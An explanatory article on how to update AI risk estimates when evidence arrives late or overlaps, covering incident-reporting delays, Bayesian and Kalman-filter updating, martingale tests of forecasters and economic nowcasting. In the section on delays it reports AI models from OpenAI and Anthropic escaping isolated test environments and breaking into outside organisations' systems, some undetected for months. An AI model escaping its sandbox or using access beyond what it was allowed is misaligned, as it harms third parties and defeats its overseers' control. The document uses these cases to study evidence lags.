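# Updating AI risk estimates when evidence arrives unevenly and with lags

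## What is being estimated, and when the evidence arrives

An AI risk estimate is the estimated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a given harm. Companies and governments use these estimates to decide how much testing a system needs before release, which safeguards are worth the money, and whether to restrict a model. The evidence arrives at very different times. Companies usually publish test scores on the day they release a model. Surveys of who uses it follow some months later, and the public may learn of a harm the model caused half a year after the event, or never. Anyone updating an estimate has to decide how much each new piece of evidence should change it while some of the most relevant evidence is still missing. Economists, election forecasters and epidemiologists face the same problem with late data, and some of their methods also apply to AI.

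### Harm, threshold and date

A risk estimate is the probability that a specified harm happens by a specified date. The harm needs a threshold (how many deaths, how much money lost) so that people can tell afterwards whether it happened. "There is a 10% risk from AI" is not an estimate in this sense, because it specifies neither a harm nor a date to check.

Changing only the deadline in the definition of an event can change the estimate a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it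 comes by 2031. Multiplying these together gives a probability of about 31% by 2035 and about 15% by 2031, though this is rough because medians do not strictly multiply.

If the threshold is raised to the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median for 2050 drops to 5% in a scenario where AI capabilities progress rapidly, and to 1% where progress is slow. The estimate also depends on which catastrophes are counted. Again assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100, and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

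Estimates from different surveys are even harder to compare. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, between late 2025 and late 2030. A million deaths is a far stricter threshold than the other panel's 50, yet this estimate is higher than the probability of about 15% that the other panel's answers imply for 2031.

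The difference in definitions must explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms on the scale of civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. They reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the other survey reported medians. The two surveys also had different respondents. We don't know how much real disagreement remains after accounting for these differences. The researchers warn that small changes to their severity scale could push individual risks across the 10% line they used for comparison. A rise in an estimate from one year to the next is therefore informative only if the harm, the threshold and the target date have stayed the same.

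### Four delays

Four delays separate a harmful event from a settled figure in a dataset. The detection delay runs from the event until somebody notices it, and the disclosure delay runs from then until somebody tells the public. Together they make up the reporting lag, the time between an event and its first public report. The entry delay runs from that report until a dataset includes the event. The revision delay runs from the first published figure to the corrected one.

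A case from 2026 shows how unequal these can be. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own old cybersecurity tests (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet when it should not have been able to. Anthropic published this on 30 July, but the earliest incidents dated back to April, and two of the three organisations the models had broken into had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

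The detection delay for the earliest incidents was about three months, and the disclosure delay was at most a week. Without OpenAI's announcement, the detection delay could have been much longer, because nobody was looking. In September, Anthropic revised the count to four. A wider scan, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no other case as serious. The count of four excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests.

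Many AI harms never reach a public database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the series of filters they must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user passes these filters easily. The paper's example of a harm that gets lost is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The lender may replace the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

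Reporting an incident to a regulator does not end the disclosure delay either. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no mandate to share those reports with the public. An official and an outside researcher may therefore reasonably hold different estimates on the same day.

Recording incidents in a dataset introduces further distortions. Two of the main public collections are the AI Incident Database, where contributors submit mostly news articles and human editors sort them, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news stories automatically. The OECD system uses a rolling four-day window, so coverage that resumes a month later may show up as a new event. Dates are also often missing. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched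 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. For 865 of them, nearly half, the records gave no date on which the harm began, so the reporting lag cannot be calculated from the records, and the researchers had to use the date under which the database listed the incident. Where the dates do exist, the lag can be long. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a mean of 170 days for 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles.

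### Vintages

A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given day, before later additions and corrections. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts one vintage. It covers 2012 to 2024 and was last updated on 8 April 2025. According to a note beside the chart, the counts in the underlying database keep changing, including those for past years. The 2024 bar therefore shows the number of 2024 incidents in the database when the copy was made, and a later chart could show a different number for that year.

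A data vintage should be labelled with its counting rules as well as its date. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents in copies of three incident databases taken in early September 2026. Some months earlier, Mengesha and colleagues had counted 9,218 in the OECD's monitor alone. The September total is lower because Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD reports for actual harm and merged duplicates.

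Vintages matter most when someone judges an old forecast. Suppose that in June 2026 a forecaster gave a small probability to the claim that Anthropic's models had already broken into outside organisations during tests. The claim was true, but Anthropic itself had not yet found the incidents, so the forecaster could hardly have known. Comparing the forecast with the outcome shows how accurate it was, but judging whether the forecaster used the evidence well requires checking what was public that June.

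Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count under the survey's rules because the models had already been released, but it was plainly relevant. A reader who saw the 50% figure in July might easily have assumed that the experts had taken the order into account.

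Testing a forecasting method on past data requires the same care. A method given today's corrected figures for 2024 has information that nobody had in 2024, so it will look better than it would have been at the time. Economists archive earlier versions of the data for this reason, because statistical offices keep revising figures long after the first release.

### Seven kinds of evidence

For AI to do harm on any scale, a system must have the relevant capability, people must use it (or it must act on its own), and that use or action must go wrong. Each kind of evidence covers one of these steps. The delays in the table are rough. Those for usage surveys come from the surveys Mengesha and colleagues cite, which appeared two to five months after fieldwork.

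| Evidence | Typical delay | Later revision | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores (results on standard tests) | Days after a model's release | Uncommon; testers sometimes correct or rerun a test | Capability |
| Evaluations by outside testers | Days to months after testers get access | Occasional | Capability, and behaviour under test conditions |
| Company revenue | Weeks after the quarter ends for listed companies; irregular for private ones | Occasional restatement | Use |
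| Usage surveys | Two to five months after fieldwork | Rare; a new round replaces the old one | Use |
| Productivity trials | Several months to more than a year | Some, between first draft and final version | Effects of use on work |
| Labour statistics | Weeks for the first figure; possibly years before an effect of AI stands out | Routine | Effects of use, including lost jobs |
| Incident reports | Often months; many harms never appear | Continual, including for past years | Harm |

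A statistical office can publish last month's employment figure within weeks, but the figure may barely reflect the effects of a model that came out last month. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives three reasons: people need time to fit AI systems into their work, effects on productivity and revenue take time to appear, and researchers then need time to collect and analyse the data. Its summary of 2025 reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% within the year. Over the same period, the evidence on productivity was mixed and the effects on the labour market as a whole were limited. These facts alone don't show whether the effects were small or delayed.

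Incident reports stand closest to harm, but their number depends on other things as well. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors, which amount to a simple product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

Exposure here is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If use doubles and nothing else changes, the count of reported incidents doubles, even though each conversation is as safe as before. A burst of press attention can also raise the count without any change in use.

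### From evidence to a new estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged.

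Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a cyberattack by an AI system that does $100 billion of damage before some fixed date. An outside tester then reports that a new model can carry out a complex attack without human help. The forecaster thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the disaster is going to happen, and a 40% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability from 20% to about 27%. If the news had instead been of a real attack close to this scale, the forecaster might have judged it six times as probable if the disaster is going to happen as if it is not. The odds would then be 1.5 and the probability 60%.

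These ratios are invented, but the difference between them is typical. In many possible futures, AI systems become capable of serious attacks but defences hold, or nobody with the motive gets access, so a demonstration of the capability is nearly as likely in good outcomes as in bad ones. The ratio can still be large where the lack of that capability was the main obstacle to harm. Benchmark scores can also miss the relevant behaviour altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

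Capability measurements therefore arrive first, and the evidence closest to harm arrives last. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Waiting also has limited value because the systems change while the data accumulate. By the time the incident record for one generation of models is reasonably complete, companies may well have released the next, with new benchmark scores and no incident record yet.

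## The theory of updating on late, overlapping and missing evidence

Bayes' rule with odds handles one piece of evidence about one fixed hypothesis, but most of what matters for AI risk changes over time. For example, the rate at which AI agents do serious damage, per million tasks, changes whenever a company releases a new model or repairs an old one. No company knows the true rate even for its own models. Statisticians call a changing quantity like this a hidden state when people can learn about it only through imperfect signals. Some of those signals arrive months late.

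### A hidden state and its signals

The textbook *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) describes a model with two rules, one for how the state changes from one period to the next and one for how each measurement depends on the state. In the simplest version, the state takes a random step every month, and a measurement equals the state plus a random error. The forecaster alternates between predicting and updating.

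To predict, the forecaster carries last month's estimate forward. The best guess stays where it was, but the uncertainty grows, because the state may have moved in the meantime. With uncertainty expressed as a variance (the average squared error):

variance before the signal = last month's variance + variance of one month's change

To update, the forecaster moves part of the way towards the new signal:

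new estimate = old estimate + weight × (signal − old estimate)

weight = variance before the signal / (variance before the signal + variance of the signal's error)

The variance then shrinks to (1 − weight) times what it was.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate for February is 10 damaging failures per million tasks, with a variance of 3, and each month's change adds 1 to the variance. The prediction for March is then 10, with a variance of 4. An audit of the March logs finds 14, with an error variance of 4. The audit gets a weight of 4/8, so the estimate rises to 12 and the variance falls to 2. A quick user survey that also gave 14, but with an error variance of 12, would get a weight of only 4/16 and raise the estimate to 11.

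The error variance has to include every source of difference between the signal and the state, and sampling error is often the smallest. A benchmark with 10,000 questions measures a model's score very precisely, but that score may still be a poor signal of how often agents do damage in real offices, and another 10,000 questions would not improve it.

### A report about March that arrives in June

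Now suppose the March audit comes out in June, and there have been no other data since February. The forecaster's estimate for June is still 10, but its variance has grown to 7. The audit measures risk in March, so treating it as a measurement of June would be a mistake. The audit would get a weight of 7/11, and the June estimate would become 12.5, with a variance of 2.5.

The correct procedure is to revise the March estimate from 10 to 12 and carry the result forward. The June estimate is then 12, with a variance of 2 + 3 = 5. The shortcut gives a similar estimate but only half the uncertainty that the evidence supports, so the forecaster will adjust too little when the next signal arrives.

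If other signals came in between, the forecaster has to process them again. An appendix to *To Compute or not to Compute?* (2022), an engineering paper about sensor networks, gives a procedure that sorts the measurements by the time they describe and repeats the update and predict steps from the oldest to the present. Suppose an April survey had given 10, with an error variance of 5. With the audit in its proper place, the estimate for April before the survey is 12, and the survey pulls it down to 11.25. The June estimate is therefore also 11.25. Without the audit it would have been 10, so the late report moves it by 1.25 rather than 2, because the April survey already contained some information about where the rate was going.

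Engineers who track aircraft and vehicles worked on this problem because measurements from different sensors reach the computer in the wrong order. Bar-Shalom (2000), in *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking*, derived an exact correction for a late measurement. The ordinary formula doesn't work backwards because the current state also reflects random changes since the measurement was taken. Challa, Evans and colleagues (2002), in *A fixed-lag smoothing solution to out-of-sequence information fusion problems*, estimate past and current states jointly, so that late evidence about one also revises the other. Someone forecasting AI risk can do a rough version of this by letting new evidence revise their estimates for the past year as well as their latest one.

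*On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023) gives a way to judge how late a measurement must be before a tracker can safely ignore it. This applies only to estimates of the present. A report about March 2026 that appears two years later may hardly change the estimated failure rate for 2028, but it could still settle whether a particular harm happened that March, and it would show that such reports can take two years.

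### Three benchmarks with one cause

These formulas assume that the signals' errors are independent. In Särkkä and Svensson's model, this means that someone who knew the true state would learn nothing about one measurement from the others. The errors in evidence about AI are often not independent.

Take again the forecaster who gives a 20% probability to a disastrous AI cyberattack. A new model's scores then jump on three hacking benchmarks. All three depend on whether the company has found a better way to train models on long programming tasks. Suppose such a breakthrough has a 60% probability if the disaster is coming and 30% if it is not. With the breakthrough, each score has a 90% chance of jumping; without it, 10%. Apart from that shared cause, the benchmarks are independent. (All these numbers are invented.)

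A jump on one benchmark has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 if the disaster is coming and 0.34 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.71. When several benchmarks jump, the correct update uses the probability of all the jumps together under each hypothesis, rather than multiplying the odds by 1.71 for each jump.

| Jumps seen | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct estimate | Ratio if counted as independent | Resulting estimate |
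|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 30% | 1.71 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 33% | 2.91 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 33% | 4.96 | 55% |

After the first result, the other two together add only about three percentage points. Even a hundred such benchmarks could not push the combined ratio above 2, the ratio that certainty about the breakthrough would give (60% divided by 30%). For each new result, the forecaster should estimate how much more probable it is under the hypothesis *given the results already counted*. Here the successive ratios are 1.71, 1.15 and 1.02.

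Shared errors have the same effect on measured rates. If three audits each have an error variance of 4 and their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 1.33. If 3 of those 4 units come from a faulty logging tool that all three auditors used, the average has an error variance of 3.33, which is barely better than a single audit.

Delay makes overlap harder to notice. An expert survey published in autumn may largely reflect benchmark results that the forecaster already counted in the spring. Economists use a formal method, the dynamic factor model, to handle many overlapping series, and the next section explains it.

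### Silence as evidence

Forecasters also have to decide what to make of hearing nothing. Suppose the prior probability that a serious incident occurred last quarter is 10%, and 30% of such incidents would be public by now. If there was an incident, the probability of silence is 70%. If there was none, it is 100%, ignoring false reports. So:

probability of an incident, given silence = 0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 7.2%

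The absence of reports becomes stronger evidence as time passes. By the time half of such incidents would have become public, the estimate falls to 5.3%. But if 20% of them never become public, the estimate can never fall below 0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%.

The updated estimate depends heavily on the reporting lag, which the forecaster often has to guess. Someone who thinks 80% of incidents would be public by now, when the true share is 30%, will lower their estimate to 2.2% when the evidence supports lowering it only to 7.2%. The share also depends on whether anyone is looking for incidents. Until Anthropic searched its old test runs in July 2026, the lack of news about break-ins by its models was almost no evidence that none had happened. The absence of further serious cases after the wider scan was considerably stronger evidence.

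### Why the average revision is zero

Before the quarter's news comes in, the same forecaster can work out how the estimate might change. There is a 3% chance of a report (10% × 30%), which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 97% chance of silence, which would lower it to 7.2%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 10%, the forecaster's current estimate.

For any evidence, the average of a rational forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by how probable the forecaster thinks each one is, equals the present estimate. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the average were higher than the present estimate, the forecaster would already have grounds to raise that estimate. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that a likely small revision in one direction must therefore be balanced by an unlikely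 large revision in the other.

This means that a forecaster cannot expect a revision in a known direction *on average*, but the direction of the next revision can still be predictable. In the example, the forecaster is 97% sure that the next revision will be downwards, and still has no reason to lower the estimate now. People often take the principle to mean that the direction should be unpredictable too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote on the website Edge that changes in his beliefs should ideally approximate a random walk, and that he should find it impossible to predict how they will change, which is too strong.

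The property is also relative to the forecaster's own information. An employee of an AI company who has seen unpublished test results may be able to predict whether outside forecasters will raise or lower their estimates next month, even if those forecasters are perfectly rational.

A rational forecaster whose estimate is 10% can therefore expect at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%, and at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 30%. If either chance were higher, the average future estimate would exceed 10% even if it fell to zero in every other case.

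### Testing forecasts before the outcome is known

People usually judge forecasts by comparing them with outcomes, which isn't yet possible for a forecast about 2050. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test that needs only the forecasts themselves. The test compares two quantities for a series of probabilities, movement and uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. The uncertainty of a probability p is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction over any period.

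In their example, someone watches two fair coins being tossed one after the other and estimates the probability that both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

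Now take a risk estimate that goes from 10% to 30% and back to 10%:

movement = 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08

uncertainty reduction = 0.10 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0

The forecaster has changed their mind twice and ended up no more certain. If this happened on average over many questions, it would be a sign of over-reaction. Nobody needs to know whether the harm occurs to run the test, because the equality holds between any two dates, even if both are long before the deadline.

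A single path shows very little, though. A rational forecaster at 10% can have up to a one-in-three chance of reaching 30%, and from there up to a seven-in-nine chance of falling back to 10%, so the round trip can have a probability of up to 26%. Three such round trips in a row have a probability of at most 1.7%, which would be suspicious only if somebody had named the two levels before seeing the path. For paths of any shape that start at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin's bound gives a 5% cutoff of 1.64 for total movement, about twenty times the movement in the example. They consider such cutoffs conservative.

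Showing that an estimate moves too little is even harder. Suppose a candidate will win an election unless they make a gaffe during a long campaign, and their estimated chance of winning starts at 50%. Each day without a gaffe raises the estimate a little. If it climbs to 100% in a hundred steps of half a percentage point, the total movement is only 0.0025, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. Yet a rational observer's estimate would follow this path half the time.

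Augenblick and Rabin therefore average over many forecasts, and suggest that the total movement in the data should be at least 3. A forecast that starts at 10% and is followed to its outcome has an expected movement of 0.09, so reaching 3 takes more than thirty separate questions, and many more if the outcomes are still far away. When they applied the test to over three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% too much movement on average. In sports betting markets, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal.

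A simpler test plots each revision against the previous estimate and fits a line. *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, uses the slope of that line, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so beliefs become entrenched. A negative slope can indicate over-reaction, but *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that noise in the reported beliefs also produces one. If a forecaster believes 10% but carelessly types 13%, the next report will probably be lower even with no news. When the noise has half the spread of the true beliefs, a rational reasoner will have a slope of about −0.2.

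### Carlsmith's argument about AI risk

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) is the best-known application of these ideas to AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a report on existential risk from AI, noticed that many people became more worried each time a better model came out. That made sense if the model surprised them. But many had expected AI to keep improving, and he argued that these people should worry in advance about what they expected to see.

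Carlsmith's main example uses GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It will probably rise to 50%, but the less likely but larger fall to 10% balances this. Carlsmith suspected that many people in this position say 10% today, because GPT-6 is abstract to them, and would jump to 50% once they could use it. Someone like that would agree today to a future bet on terms they would consider bad when the time came.

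He found the same inconsistency in his own work. In 2021 he had given a 5% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% probability to the relevant advanced systems being developed by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the systems arrive. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify when facing such machines, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. People with very low estimates must consider it very unlikely that evidence will ever raise them substantially. The philosopher David Thorstad had once put the risk at one in five million. At that level a rational forecaster must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that lifts the estimate above 0.2%.

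Expecting to be more afraid later is not always a reason to raise one's estimate now. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a flying phobia, who knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane but should not raise their estimate beforehand. On AI, he generally trusts his future self more because that self will have seen more. Whether to trust one's future self is a judgement about people that mathematics can't settle. Someone who says 10% today and expects to say 50% next year, with no surprise in between, is making a mistake somewhere, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which number is wrong.

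Carlsmith also accepts that some people should expect to become more worried. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passengers have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, in which case they should raise their estimate of the risk to 10%, even though they will probably survive. A person who thinks that advanced AI is likely, and that it carries a small risk of disaster, is in a similar position. The missing sign justifies only a two-point rise, so a passenger who jumps to 50% has either learned something else or made a mistake.

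One commenter gave a case that goes the other way. If there is a 1% chance of disaster every year until 2050 and none afterwards, the estimate should fall each year that nothing happens, from 21% at the end of 2026 to 13% ten years later. Another pointed out that volatility has limits too. An estimate should have no more than about a half-percent chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

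Another reader questioned how predictable the progress had been. Around 2018 to 2021, some people inferred from OpenAI's figures that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so they expected progress to stall. The reader wrote that the real doubling time was more like six to ten months, and that the returns to extra computing power were better than early research had suggested. People who had expected a stall therefore had good grounds to be surprised by GPT-4 and to revise their estimates upwards.

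The reply with the widest consequences concerned slow trends. It drew on *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024), which examines professional forecasts of interest rates and official US forecasts of economic growth. Those forecasts are biased, and past revisions predict their errors, which looks irrational. The paper shows that rational forecasters can produce the same pattern if they do not know how the economy works and must learn it from the data. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to fast AI progress and 70% to slow. If progress is fast, their estimates rise year after year, and if it is slow, they fall. The revisions average out across both possibilities, but we observe only one, so they can look biased even when the forecaster is rational.

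### Error, luck or a skewed distribution

Several revisions in the same direction are not necessarily a sign of bad forecasting, because small rises can be likely if the possible falls are large and rare. Suppose a risk estimate goes from 10% to 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% and 20%. A rational forecaster at 10% may have up to a 10/12 chance of reaching 12%, then up to a 12/14 chance of reaching 14%, and so on. Multiplying these gives the whole run a probability of up to 10/20, or 50%. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability would be about 3%. The 50% limit depends only on the first and last estimates, not on the number of steps.

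Questions with a deadline often produce long runs like this. A comment on the LessWrong post *Is Metaculus slow to update* describes a bet that a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. If no zero comes up, the correct probability falls every day, from 65% to 0%. Someone who saw only that path might think the forecaster was slow to update. But over many such bets, the probability would jump to 100% in nearly two thirds of them, and the average revision would be zero.

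Many independent questions are therefore much more informative than one long run. If forty unrelated estimates start at 10%, a rational forecaster should expect at most twenty of them, on average, ever to double. The probability of thirty or more doubling would be about one in 900, so luck would be a poor explanation. The post about Metaculus, a forecasting platform, similarly examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On average, a forecast that rose one day was slightly more likely to fall the next, which the author attributed to noise. Only the questions with the most forecasters showed a little momentum, and the author was not fully convinced that it was real.

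Forty questions about AI are a much weaker test, because many of them respond to the same news. If one unexpectedly strong model raises thirty estimates, that is closer to one surprise than to thirty. Augenblick and Rabin's test also registers too much movement when an estimate climbs slowly from 10% to 20%, because the estimate gets closer to 50% and its uncertainty rises. This happens even if the climb was slow because the forecaster was under-reacting. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at catching drift towards one particular outcome.

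The timing of the revisions can help separate these explanations. If the evidence justified going from 10% to 30% in March, and the forecaster got there in four steps by July with nothing new published in between, the forecaster under-reacted at first. If late reports about March came out in each of those months, the same path may be reasonable. The strength of each piece of news also matters. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people tend to over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones.

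A forecaster can make the check much more precise by writing down conditional estimates beforehand. Suppose that before a model's release they see a 70% chance that it will score above some threshold, and would put the risk at 12% if it does. If their current estimate is 10%, they must put the risk at about 5% if it doesn't, because the weighted average of the two has to equal 10%. If the model passes the threshold and they move to 12%, they are making the update they planned. If they move to 20% instead, they should be able to name what they learned beyond the score. If they can't, either the original 12% was too low or the 20% is too high.

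## How economists estimate the present from staggered data

The US government publishes its first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, about four weeks after each quarter ends. The first official growth figure covering January therefore comes out in late April, and in the euro area the wait is two or three weeks longer. Central banks and companies have to make decisions in the meantime, so economists produce nowcasts, which are estimates of the present or recent past based on data already published. The accuracy of nowcasts is unusually easy to check because each one can eventually be compared with an official figure.

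### The ragged edge

Many monthly series contain information about GDP, and each has its own delay. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, list the delays for 24 US series, based on the releases of January 2011. If those delays held all year, a forecaster on 22 March would have the following:

| Series | Delay after the period ends | Latest period available on 22 March |
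|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed business survey | −10 days | March |
| Employment | 7 days | February |
| Industrial production | 14 days | February |
| Personal consumption | 29 days | January |
| Exports | 43 days | January |
| GDP | 28 days | October to December |

The survey has a negative delay because it comes out before the month is over. Economists call the uneven end of such a dataset its ragged edge. A forecaster can cut every series back to the last month that all of them cover, but here that would be January, and two months of survey answers would be lost. The forecaster can instead copy the last known value into each blank, but this treats a guess as a measurement.

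### One factor behind many series

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, solved the problem with a dynamic factor model. The model relies on the fact that most economic series rise and fall together, so a few unobserved factors can account for most of their shared movement. With a single factor, it has two equations:

value of a series = its average + loading × factor + error specific to that series

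factor this month = a × factor last month + shock

The loading measures how strongly a series responds to the factor, and *a* how much of last month's factor carries over. A third equation turns the factor into a nowcast:

GDP growth = constant + b × factor over the quarter + error

The model reduces the number of quantities to estimate. Giannone and colleagues used about 200 monthly series but had fewer than 100 quarters of GDP, too few to estimate a separate effect for each series. With two factors, the GDP equation has only three coefficients. Bańbura and colleagues used one factor for their 24 series and got similar results with two.

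The first two equations have the same form as the hidden-state model in the previous section, with the factor as the hidden state. The predict-and-update procedure described there is known as the Kalman filter. Giannone and colleagues adjust it to handle blanks by giving every missing entry an infinite error variance, which reduces the entry's weight to zero. Until other March figures are released, the March estimate depends only on the March survey and the factor's estimated value in February. The filter also produces an expected value for each blank, which becomes important once the real figure arrives.

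Giannone and colleagues estimate the loadings from the months for which every series is complete, then run the filter over the whole dataset, including the ragged edge. Bańbura and colleagues alternate between estimating the factor from the current loadings and re-estimating the loadings from the factor until the results settle. Their method also works with series that began at different dates.

### Joining months and quarters

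GDP is quarterly and most of the other series are monthly. Bańbura and colleagues treat GDP as a series with missing entries as well: it has an unobserved growth rate every period, and the official figure reveals a combination of those rates once a quarter. In a monthly model, growth in the first quarter is approximately:

(March + 2 × February + 3 × January + 2 × December + November) / 3

where each month stands for growth over the month before. The weights follow from comparing January, February and March with October, November and December. March output differs from December output by the growth of January, February and March. February differs from November by the growth of December, January and February, and January differs from October by the growth of November, December and January. January appears in all three comparisons, March and November in only one.

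A permanent 0.3% rise in output in January adds 0.3 points to first-quarter growth, while the same rise in March adds only 0.1. Monthly growth rates for November and December carry a third of the total weight, so data about the previous quarter are still useful for nowcasting this one.

### Only the surprise moves the estimate

Suppose the nowcast for GDP growth is 2.0%. The model's expected value for a monthly series is 0.3, the published figure is 0.5, and the series has a weight of 0.8. Then:

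revision = weight × (published figure − expected figure) = 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.16

The nowcast rises to 2.16%. If the figure had been 0.3, the nowcast would have stayed at 2.0%, because the estimate already included growth of that size. If it had been 0.1, the nowcast would have fallen to 1.84%, even though the series was still growing. When several figures come out together, the revision is the sum of their weighted surprises. (Economists usually call a surprise "news".)

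For a single release, the weight is the covariance between the surprise and the error in the GDP nowcast, divided by the variance of the surprise. A series gets a large weight if its surprises have reliably come with errors in the nowcast. Economists calculate the weight from decades of data, so a weight of 0.8 reflects how surprises and errors moved together in the past.

A list of surprises and weights also shows why a nowcast moved. The New York Fed publishes such a list each week with its Staff Nowcast, a dynamic factor model. In the week to 20 January 2023, for instance, the estimate fell mainly because retail sales and industrial production were weaker than the model had predicted (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023, *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*).

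Estimates change when new figures arrive, but also when statistical offices correct old data and when economists re-estimate the model's parameters, which determine how the model converts data into an estimate. According to Almuzara and colleagues, parameter changes accounted for 6% of the Staff Nowcast's movement in 2017–2019 and 19% after the pandemic, in 2021–2022.

### Rough early data and precise late data

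The value of a release depends on what the forecaster already knows. Suppose the factor has a variance of 4. A survey with an error variance of 4 comes out first and cuts the factor's variance to 2. A production figure with an error variance of 2 then cuts it to 1. The survey removes more variance than the production figure, even though it is less precise, because it comes out first.

If the production figure had come first, it would have removed 2.67 units and left only 0.33 for the survey to remove. The final variance is 1 in both cases, so the order changes only how much each release contributes. Giannone and colleagues point out that if two series always move exactly together, the second to be published adds no information.

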